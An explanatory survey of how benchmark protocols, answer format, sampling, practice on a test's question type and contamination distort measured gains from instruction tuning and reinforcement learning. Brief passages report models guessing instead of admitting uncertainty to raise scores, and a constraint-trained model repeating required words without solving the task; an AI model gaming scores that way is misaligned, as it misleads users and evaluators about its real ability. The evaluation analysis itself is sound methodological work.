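These experiments compared models with one another, not base models with their tuned versions. Still, examples that show only the answer could easily teach a base model the format while stopping a tuned model from reasoning. That would raise the base model's score and lower the tuned model's, making the gain from tuning look smaller. If the test is meant to allow reasoning, the examples should include the working.

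### Answer probabilities or written answers

Multiple-choice questions can be scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the options. A base model then doesn't have to write an answer that a script can parse, so this method tends to narrow the gap between the base and tuned models. It can also misjudge a tuned model, which may naturally start its reply with a sentence instead of an option letter.

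*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested tuned models on the same questions with 12 prompt templates. Under probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model compared the written answers with the answer key, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Across four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring, not the models.

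In the multiple-choice tests, written answers replaced probabilities at the same time as a judge replaced a fixed rule, so the judge may not be what made the ranking stable. On the MATH benchmark, where both methods read written answers, a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions kept the ranking as stable as the judge did (0.96 for each). Averages can also be stable when the verdicts on individual questions are not. Human raters reached the same verdict across all 12 templates on only 73% of the questions.

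Earlier work had treated the problem mostly as a weakness of the models. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues drew attention to the effects of prompt formatting. Alzahrani and colleagues, in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), found that small changes, such as reordering the options or selecting the answer by another method, moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. Some of that movement probably came from the scoring rule.

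It also matters which text the probabilities are for. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 base and tuned models on ten multiple-choice datasets in two ways. In one, the model read the question with its options and wrote an answer. In the other, it saw no question at all. An auxiliary model had turned each option into a statement, and the testers counted the statement with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. For a statement of N tokens,

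perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

so a low value means that the model assigns the wording a high probability. Tuning hardly changed accuracy on the statements, while written answers improved sharply with tuning and with size. When the researchers scored the options in their original multiple-choice context, the probabilities behaved like the written answers. The divide therefore lies less between probabilities and text than between showing the model a choice and not showing it one.

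Bondielli and colleagues think that tuning mainly improves how a model turns its existing preferences into a selected answer, and some of this improvement may come from practice on multiple-choice questions. Another explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the statement test may not be sensitive enough to detect new knowledge. Perplexity also depends on how natural a statement sounds, and the two best-ranked statements usually had almost the same perplexity.

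### How much of a gain is format

When the model writes its answer, a script has to find it. Let F be the probability that the script can read an answer, and A the probability that the answer is correct given that the script can read it. Then

score = F × A

Take some invented numbers:

| Model | Readable (F) | Correct if readable (A) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.75 | 45.0% |
| Tuned | 0.98 | 0.74 | 72.5% |

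The apparent gain is 27.5 points, yet the tuned model is slightly less accurate whenever both models produce something readable. To split such a gain exactly, write F̄ and Ā for the averages over the two models and use

gain = (F_tuned − F_base) × Ā + (A_tuned − A_base) × F̄

Here the format part is 0.38 × 0.745, or 28.3 points, and the accuracy part is −0.01 × 0.79, or −0.8 points, so the whole gain comes from format.

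Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, found a real case much like this. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on a large collection of tasks and tested it on classification tasks outside the training set. With one training example per task, the share of answers that were valid labels rose from 27% to 97%, and overall accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%. Dividing overall accuracy by the share of valid labels gives A, the accuracy among valid answers, which was 47% before tuning and 44% after. Of the 30-point gain, the change in format accounts for about +32 points and the change in A for about −2.

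A baseline that picked a valid label at random scored 42.6%, so the lightly tuned model did no better than guessing. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, which means further training added something besides format. The model was small and predates chat assistants, so the exact proportions won't carry over to current models. The check takes almost no effort and is still worth running.

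Format can also reverse a ranking. In the same paper, the tuned models T0 and Tk-Instruct scored 34.0% and 44.3% on classification, but T0 produced a valid label only 65% of the time. When Kung and Peng restricted both models' output to valid labels, T0 rose to 51.3% and Tk-Instruct to 47.1%. The formula would have predicted about 52.7% for T0 (34.0 divided by 0.646), close to the measured 51.3%.

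Accuracy on readable answers (A) isn't always a fair comparison, because it covers different questions for each model. A base model may produce readable answers mainly on easy questions, which raises its A. Comparing accuracy only on the questions where both models gave a readable answer avoids this problem. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions without an extractable answer, and a version trained on reasoning examples left 76. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was 17.4% and 17.5%, respectively.

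Some of those missing answers were refusals to guess. Guessing instead of saying "I don't know" can only raise a score that counts correct answers, but the confident errors it produces don't help users. A tester should therefore count refusals separately from answers that the script failed to read.

The rest of a format gain helps users whose software parses the output, but it is not an improvement in mathematical ability.

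### Sampling and the number of tries

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most likely one. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature for nine models on three mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy changed by up to 15 points. They recommend finding the best setting for each model. They also found that a tight limit on output length cuts off long solutions before the answer appears. This will usually lower the score of whichever model writes more, and reasoning training tends to make outputs longer.

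The number of tries has an even larger effect. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a question that the model solves with probability p on each independent try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the benchmark score is the average over questions. In practice a tester draws n answers, with n at least k, counts the c correct ones and estimates pass@k for that question as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

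Suppose a tuned model always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest, while a base model has a 10% chance of solving any question on each try. The tuned model leads by 60% to 10% with one try, but the base model leads by 88% to 60% with 20 tries. Both results are correct, because pass@1 measures what a user gets from a single request, while pass@20 measures what a user could get from 20 tries with a reliable way to pick out the right answer, such as a unit test for code.

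Tu and colleagues warn against confusing pass@k with avg@k and maj@k. Avg@k is the mean single-try accuracy over k samples, so extra samples make it more precise but not higher. Maj@k is the accuracy of the most common answer among the k samples. They also note that papers often report pass@k for the trained model but give the base model fewer tries, so part of the reported gain comes from the extra tries.

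When the base and trained models get the same large number of tries, the gains from reinforcement learning often shrink. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) takes this as evidence that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) draws answers from the base model with a better sampling algorithm. Without any training, this method roughly matched reinforcement learning even on single tries. Tu and colleagues cite other work in which prolonged training reached solutions that sampling from the base model did not, so it remains unclear whether the base model generally contains the trained model's reasoning paths.

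Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the gain can depend on both the number of tries and the type of training. They compared models on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. DeepScaleR, made by applying reinforcement learning to an already tuned model, led that model by 9.0 points with one try and by 0.2 with ten. For s1.1-7B, which had supervised training on reasoning examples, the lead over its starting model grew from 5.7 points to 13.5.

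### Eight pairs of models under an uneven protocol

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, by Munjal and colleagues, is the broadest recent comparison of base and tuned models, and several of these choices differ in it at once. It tested base and tuned versions of eight models, with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters, using pass@20 throughout. The figures below are the tuned model's score minus the base model's, in points. MedCalc is a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations, and the last two columns apply different graders to Math-500 (the same benchmark as MATH-500).

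| Model | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, eight examples | MedCalc, zero-shot | Math-500, standard grader | Math-500, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.7 | +2.6 | −12.3 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | −14.5 | −3.2 | −22.6 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama3-3B | +5.2 | +7.4 | −33.1 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −29.7 | +3.1 | +4.8 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
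| Llama3-70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | −6.8 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +2.8 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | −6.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Without examples, seven of the eight base models beat their tuned versions on GSM8K, by as much as 32.7 points. With eight examples, the base model leads in half the pairs, and no gap exceeds 7.4 points. The results changed mostly because the tuned models improved. Llama3-70B's tuned version rose from 58.2% to 91.5%, while its base version rose only from 90.8% to 95.4%.

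The way the test collected answers is a more plausible cause of the tuned models' low scores without examples than a lack of ability. The tuned Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, solved 67.6% of these school problems within 20 tries, while the much smaller tuned Qwen3-0.6B solved 84.8%.

The protocol differed between the base and tuned models in how answers were sampled, formatted and extracted. For the base models, the researchers used a decoder that takes the 20 most likely first tokens and continues each one separately, which produces 20 different attempts. For the tuned models, they drew 20 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05, so low that most of the attempts would have been nearly identical. "Pass@20" therefore gave the base models roughly 20 distinct tries and the tuned models little more than one. The tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured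 data format, whereas the base models answered in free text and a small auxiliary model extracted their answers.

The paper doesn't report what fraction of answers were unreadable, so the share due to format is a guess. If the tuned Kimi-K2 was as accurate without examples as with them (95.8%), an F of about 0.71 would explain its low score.

On MedCalc, the extra variety probably also helped the base models by giving them more chances at a lucky guess. Kimi-K2's base version led by 28 points on diagnostic scores but trailed by 11 on laboratory values. Diagnostic scores are typically small whole numbers, which are much easier to guess than the results of laboratory calculations. A guess with a 10% chance of being right will succeed at least once in 20 independent tries about 88% of the time.

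The wording of the prompt also mattered here. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the tuned models' prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 22.1 points behind its base version to 2.8 points ahead. The base scores are identical with and without this change, so the researchers evidently used the same base results for both comparisons.

The MedCalc tables also call for caution because at least some of their scores look like copying errors. The zero-shot scores for the Qwen3-8B base model are identical in all seven categories to the one-shot scores for the Qwen3-0.6B base model. The SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B base models share six of their seven zero-shot scores.

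The two graders used on Math-500 have different rules for recognising an answer. Switching to Math-Verify raised the tuned Qwen3-14B from 78.0% to 84.4% and lowered its base version from 88.8% to 85.2%, which cut the base model's lead from 10.8 points to 0.8. For Kimi-K2 the sign of the gap flipped, though a difference of 0.4 points is only two questions out of 500. Munjal and colleagues checked some answers by hand and found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct "one quarter" because the model used a different typesetting command for the fraction. Both graders rejected the answer "C" where the key had "(C)".

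The main weakness, which Munjal and colleagues acknowledge, is that they used stronger sampling only on the base models. They wanted to know whether it would let base models match tuned ones, and they leave testing tuned models with the same sampling to future work. Their results are good evidence that the apparent gain from tuning depends on the protocol, but they give little support to the claim that base models are better.

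A more even comparison suggests the opposite. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 base models and their instruction-tuned versions on six mathematics benchmarks, using single-try accuracy and settings chosen for each model. The tuned version scored higher in 23 of the 24 comparisons. But one base model scored just 3.3% on MATH-500, perhaps partly because of a prompting failure, so some of these gains may still be overstated.

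### Weak baselines in reinforcement learning papers

Researchers have an incentive to tune the settings for their own method but not for the starting model. In their blog post *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting models' scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. In most, the starting model's score was well below what its developers or independent testers had measured. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

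A paper on "spurious rewards" reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 28.8 from correct ones. The model's score before training was about 49% in that paper, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. From the higher starting score, the gains would be about 6 points for random rewards and 14 for correct ones.

That correction may go too far, because the higher baseline comes from a different protocol. That protocol added 15 points before training and might also add some after it. The evidence shows that the original gains are unreliable, but measuring the true gains would require a fresh test of both models under the same conditions. Chandak and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish model weights and individual outputs.

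Other experiments suggest where such gains come from. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement to the chat template, which lowers the base model's score. Training then mostly restores the score the model could reach without the template. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) tested a reward for any answer the grader could read, right or wrong. Accuracy rose with the share of answers in the required box, so format contributed a lot. On some benchmarks, however, accuracy kept rising after that share had levelled off, which may reflect a real improvement in reasoning.

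In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced each training problem with random tokens and assigned rewards at random. They kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The best of 32 runs raised an OLMo-2 checkpoint from 20.5% to 68.5% on held-out arithmetic problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The training contained no problems and no information about which answers were correct, so the gain must have come from better use of abilities the model already had, better adherence to the format, or both.

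The errors don't always raise the trained models' scores. When Tu and colleagues retested published models with one grader and matched sampling, 8 of 14 scores were lower than published and 6 were higher. The largest drop was on AIME 2024, where Open-RS3 fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. Some of the published scores used a different number of samples or averaging method, so not all the differences are due to mistakes.

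### A minimum grid

A tester can cover the main choices with a small grid: both models, two prompt styles (plain text and the chat template), two numbers of worked examples (zero and a few), and two graders. This gives 16 scores from eight sets of answers, since both graders can mark the same output. One grader should be strict about format, and the other should accept a correct answer wherever it appears. Human raters working with Ariel and colleagues confirmed 98.1% of the answers that only the lenient grader had accepted, so a grader can be lenient about format without accepting many wrong answers.

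An invented example, in percent:

| Prompt | Examples | Base, strict | Base, lenient | Tuned, strict | Tuned, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0 | 45 | 66 | 58 | 70 |
| Plain text | 8 | 71 | 73 | 69 | 72 |
| Chat template | 0 | 12 | 31 | 75 | 76 |
| Chat template | 8 | 40 | 52 | 74 | 76 |

Comparing the two models under the same conditions gives gains from −2 to +63 points, depending on the conditions, and a developer could choose to publish any of them. Comparing each model at its best setting gives +4 with the strict grader and +3 with the lenient one, and these are the right figures for a claim about ability. For a claim about convenience, the tester can compare the tuned model's zero-shot score with the base model's zero-shot score in plain text, but should say that much of the difference comes from format.

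A few rules keep the comparison fair:

- Choose each model's best setting on separate practice questions, because picking the highest of several test scores inflates the result.
- Try the same number of settings for both models, including temperatures.
- Use the same number of tries, the same rule for combining them and an output limit that neither model regularly reaches. Report pass@1 even if the claim concerns a larger k.
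- For every cell, report the share of unreadable answers, the share of refusals, and the accuracy on questions where both models gave a readable answer.
- Read a sample of the answers that the two graders marked differently.

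## Separating ability from practice on the test's question type

Even when each model gets the prompt that suits it best, one may have trained on the kind of question in the test while the other has not. Training on a benchmark's kind of question, but not on its actual test items, is called test-task training. On a multiple-choice test, a model that trained on 100,000 multiple-choice questions will usually beat an equally knowledgeable model that trained on none.

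Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt introduced the term "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), where they stress that the practice breaks no rule. Many instruction-tuning datasets include the training questions that came with popular benchmarks, and pre-training often includes some practice too. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 put instruction data into pre-training, while Google and Meta chose the pre-training data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing trial mixtures on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) goes further, using a filter that keeps only the 10% of text that best matches a set of benchmark questions.

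When two models have had different amounts of practice on a test's question type, the difference between their scores mixes ability with practice, and outsiders rarely know enough about the training data to separate them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before testing it. They compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at 2,340 metres, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

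### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They estimated each model's pre-training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and divided the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after it. Around then, developers' technical reports began to mention instruction data in pre-training and similar choices. They then fitted the equation

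A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is compute, c is the level of log compute below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It came to 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data for three passes. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and some that had been guessing gained ten points or more.

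The same thing happened with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The gap fell from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 points on GSM8K.

Newer models could differ from older ones in many ways besides practice, so the researchers also created the gap deliberately by fine-tuning copies of older models on the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead over the older ones. Further practice for both groups cut the difference to 0.6 points on each test.

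After this much fine-tuning on the test's question type, compute still predicted MMLU scores very closely (R² = 0.99), so stronger models kept their lead over weaker ones.

The result is also easy to overstate because it compares models at equal training compute, not equal size. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B with similar training compute and is far cheaper to run. Users benefit from that even if the newer model gains no more accuracy per unit of training compute. The models in the study also date from mid-2024 or earlier, so the exact gaps are weak evidence about current models.

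### The same questions in another format

To test whether leaked test items explain the newer models' lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions of two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a test of common sense), in MMLU's style, with the options listed and a letter as the answer. Testers normally score both benchmarks by the cloze method, in which the model sees the question without the options, and the option whose text it assigns the highest probability as a continuation counts as its answer.

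| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions stayed the same, so the gap came only from the format. If newer models had memorised the answers, they would be expected to lead in the cloze version too. When the researchers rescored MMLU by the cloze method, the gap on that test fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. They conclude that newer models did better on MMLU largely because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they knew more. This fits the earlier finding by Bondielli and colleagues that tuning improves written multiple-choice answers much more than the ranking of bare statements.

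A tester without the resources to fine-tune a model can still check a gain by asking the same questions in another format. If the gain disappears, it came mostly from practice with the original format.

### Giving both models equal practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the correction to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For a base model and its tuned version, the procedure is:

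1. Collect practice questions of the same type as the test's, with none of its actual items. Keep some back for choosing settings.
2. Score both models without any practice. The difference is the ordinary apparent gain.
3. Fine-tune both on the same practice data. Try the same number of learning rates for each, and continue until more data no longer helps either model.
4. Score both again under the same evaluation protocol. The difference is the gain after equal practice.
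5. Repeat with a second practice dataset if possible, and report both gains.

Step 3 matters because the correction assumes that more practice would no longer help. A model that has had too little practice will still look weaker than it is. The learning rate also needs care, because fine-tuning at the standard rate lowered the accuracy of several newer models, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to reduce the rate.

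The fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips), compared with about 400 hours for the evaluations. Fine-tuning also generally requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

Suitable practice data can be hard to find, and unsuitable data removes only part of the gap. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, equal practice reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. Most of the practice questions had four options, so the models had hardly practised answering with letters from E onwards. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, equal practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6. A gap that remains after equal practice may therefore reflect poor practice data instead of ability.

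Zhang and colleagues describe the corrected gain as comparing what models can achieve after adaptation, and recommend testing models directly to measure their performance as deployed. The corrected gain is therefore the relevant one for a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records, while the ordinary gain is relevant to someone who opens a chat app and gets the model as shipped.

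### Practice without a training set

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) adapt the method for tests that have no training set. They first apply reinforcement learning with a single question and its answer, which teaches the model the task's format. The model then practises on the test's own questions without the answers. It tries each question 32 times and earns a reward for each attempt that agrees with its most common answer.

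Training on test questions, even without the answers, might only fit a model to those questions. In one experiment, models practised on half of MATH-500 and were then tested on both halves. They scored nearly the same on each, so the practice wasn't just fitting them to the particular questions.

They then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reasoning models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. In published scores, the fine-tuned models led the base model by 27.1 points on average. After equal practice on the test's question type, the lead almost disappeared. The gap also narrowed for a smaller Llama model on MATH-500, where the base version's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5% and its gap to the version trained with reinforcement learning fell from 49.4 points to 5.75.

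Prompts and answer format, rather than practice, probably explain part of the measured gain. The published scores came from different set-ups, and a base score of 0.6% suggests that the scoring script could not parse most of the base model's answers.

The practised base model has also had reinforcement learning, so it is no longer really a base model. The experiment shows that most of the published training recipes added little beyond what a short, low-compute round of practice provides, but not that tuning adds nothing.

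One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead after equal practice. Its developers had trained it on the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this kind of training can improve reasoning in a way that practice on the task does not.

Their method has practical advantages over supervised practice. When they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. With their method, accuracy varied by less than one point across three choices of the single example. For a small model on GSM8K, their method took 6.6 times as long as a direct test, compared with 32 times for supervised practice. But majority agreement is a poor reward for code, and it can fail elsewhere too. On a set of clinical cases, a model that skipped the single-example step learned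 to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

### Following instructions that a program can check

Test-task training matters especially for instruction following, since that is what instruction tuning is meant to improve. The most popular test is IFEval. According to *LIFT* (2026), it has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a short program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. All the constraints come from 25 templates, so developers can use these to generate as many training prompts as they like, and some do.

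*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, which tests whether the skill extends to other constraints. The benchmark has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or writing every Nth word in French. The paper also introduces 29 separate constraint types for training. The last three rows below show models after reinforcement learning on those 29 types and IFEval's 25, with a program checking each response (scores in percent).

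| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 31.3 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 16.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO, plus constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plus constraint training | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct, plus constraint training | 74.5 | 44.6 |

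GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading commercial models at the time, also scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models strongly overfit to IFEval's constraints.

The low IFBench scores alone don't prove that practice inflated the IFEval scores. IFBench uses deliberately difficult constraints, so even a model with no special practice on IFEval would score lower on it. Comparing how much each score changes is more informative. Between SFT and the final version, Tülu 3 gained 9.6 points on IFEval and 8.2 on IFBench, so that improvement did carry over.

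An experiment by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gives much stronger evidence of overfitting. They repeated the SFT stage without a group of synthetic datasets, one of which targeted precise instruction following. The IFEval score dropped from 72.8% to 53.6%, while the score on IFEval-OOD, a similar test with 52 new constraint types, went from 17.6% to 18.0%. The synthetic data therefore added 19 points on familiar constraints without improving performance on new ones. Later training stages raised the IFEval-OOD score to 24.3%, so the test isn't simply too hard to show improvement.

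Even within a single template, the benefit of practice can depend on the values used in training. For example, Pyatkin and colleagues trained one model with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it with limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on such non-overlapping ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked about as well as training on the test's range, or better.

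Constraint training also lowered Tülu 3's win rate on the judge benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 21.3%. In one example, the model had to work out how much a flower shop should cut its prices and include certain words in its answer. It printed the required words over and over and never solved the problem. Adding a reward for general answer quality raised the win rate to 31.6% but lowered the IFBench score to 30%, which removed most of the gain on new constraints.

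Neither IFEval nor IFBench tests everything people mean by following instructions. *LIFT* points out that both omit constraints that apply to only part of a response, as well as requirements about content. For example, a request for a polite refusal in the second paragraph combines the two.

### Development and unseen benchmarks

Developers can guard against overfitting by setting some benchmarks aside. Lambert and colleagues split their tests into a development set, which they used to choose data and settings, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at until the models were finished. Each skill had at least one test in both sets, except safety, which had no unseen test. The unseen tests also used different prompts, designed separately and meant to resemble ordinary use. The changes from SFT to the final model, in points, were:

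| Skill (development test, unseen test) | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU, GPQA) | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning (BigBench-Hard, AGIEval) | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH, DeepMind Mathematics) | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Coding (HumanEval, BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Instructions (IFEval, IFEval-OOD) | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

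Lambert and colleagues conclude that their training generalises well, and the averages support this. The exception is mathematics, where the 70B model gained 9.3 points on the development test and almost nothing on the unseen one. They attribute this mainly to format. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models had learned to use it even where the unseen test didn't require it. This interfered with their reasoning and sometimes made the answer unreadable to the script. The coding results need caution because that version of BigCodeBench has only 148 tasks, so the 70B model's gain amounts to 14 of them.

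Developers who hold out a test set can only ensure that it didn't influence their own training choices. Lambert and colleagues also compared Tülu 3 with Llama 3.1 Instruct and Hermes 3 on these unseen tests, and note that outsiders don't know whether the developers of those two models used the same tests during training.

A year later, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, kept the split for long documents. The developers used one benchmark, RULER, to guide their choices and held back another, HELMET, for the end, while acknowledging that the two overlap somewhat. For the tuned models, the main results come from a single suite, which the developers also used to select promising versions. That suite includes both IFEval and IFBench:

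| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 89.0 | 47.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 93.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.7 | 23.8 |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 68.7 | 46.3 |

Publishing both scores is useful because the two benchmarks can rank the same models in opposite orders. Qwen 3 leads K2-V2 by 18 points on IFEval but trails it by 9 on IFBench.

But IFBench is now a familiar kind of test for some models in the table. The Olmo developers added constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues to their SFT data, presumably the 29 training types. Those come from the same collection as IFBench's constraints, though the two sets don't overlap. Olmo 3.1, trained with about three times as many reinforcement learning steps as Olmo 3, gained 20.5 points on IFBench. That may well be a real improvement at following new constraints. Its lead over Qwen 3 is harder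 to interpret, since Qwen's developers may not have used similar training data. A fair comparison would require giving both models equal practice or using a newer test.

### When practice counts as learning

One argument against correcting for practice is that the practised tasks may be useful in themselves. A model that has practised writing code writes better code, and programmers won't care whether the improvement counts as ability or familiarity. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept much of this argument, noting that for some work, such as annotating legal documents, a specialist trained on the task may be preferable to a general model.

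The argument is right when the claim covers only the type of question the model practiced. "This model is better at MMLU-style questions" can be true however the developer achieved it. Broader claims ("knows more", "reasons better", "follows instructions") need evidence from a test of the same skill that uses different question templates, a different answer format and preferably a different source.

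By that standard, constraint training improved Tülu 3's real ability to follow constraints, because its IFBench score rose by 19 points on constraint types it had not been trained on. The synthetic SFT data does not meet the standard, because it helped only on IFEval's own templates. Neither does the newer base models' lead on MMLU, which nearly vanished when the format changed.

A gain that carries over to new constraints doesn't necessarily show that a model is more helpful. Pyatkin and colleagues also applied constraint training directly to the Qwen2.5-7B base model, without ordinary instruction tuning. The resulting model scored 87.8% on IFEval and 53.7% on IFBench, beating the final Tülu 3 8B on both, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.1%.

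## Checking whether test questions leaked into training

A score can also rise because of contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's own items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model that has seen a question with its answer can get it right from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions.

Test questions that leak into pre-training data can distort the measured gain from instruction tuning. The leak can raise the base and tuned scores by different amounts, so subtracting one from the other doesn't remove its effect.

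### How test items get in

Most benchmarks are files that anyone can download, often with the answers. People copy the questions into code repositories, forum posts and papers. Web crawlers collect these copies, so a developer who blocks only the benchmark's official page still gets them.

Newer kinds of training data add more ways for test questions to leak. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes training a model on whole code repositories, commit histories, and reported issues paired with the code changes that address them. The coding benchmark SWE-bench takes its tasks from issues in open-source projects, so anyone who trains on such data has to filter out the benchmark's issues and fixes.

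NVIDIA also produced about 2.8 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages from English documents, some of them question-and-answer material. If such English sources contained a test question, translation would create copies that look nothing like the original. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, cite 2023 work by Yang and colleagues in which paraphrased or translated leaks still raised test scores.

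Synthetic data can also bring test questions into training. Developers often generate it by showing a model a few sample questions and asking for more like them, and a model that has memorised a benchmark may respond with the benchmark's own questions.

### Searching the training data

A developer can search the training data for each test item. String overlap, the search that needs the least computation, looks for a long run of identical words in both texts. It finds exact copies but misses rewordings. For example, one GSM8K question asks how many bolts of fabric a robe needs if it takes two of blue and half as much white. Changing the robe to a curtain, the bolts to rolls, and the blue and white to other colours leaves no long run of matching words, but the answer is still three. String overlap also produces false alarms, for instance when a reading test quotes a famous passage that appears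 all over the web.

Semantic matching converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for training texts close to the test item. A judge model can then check the closest matches. This method can catch rewordings and, with a multilingual model, translations. But the results depend on how similar two texts must be to count as a match. If the rule is loose, a training problem with the same structure as the test item but different numbers counts as a copy, whereas a stricter rule would class it as ordinary practice.

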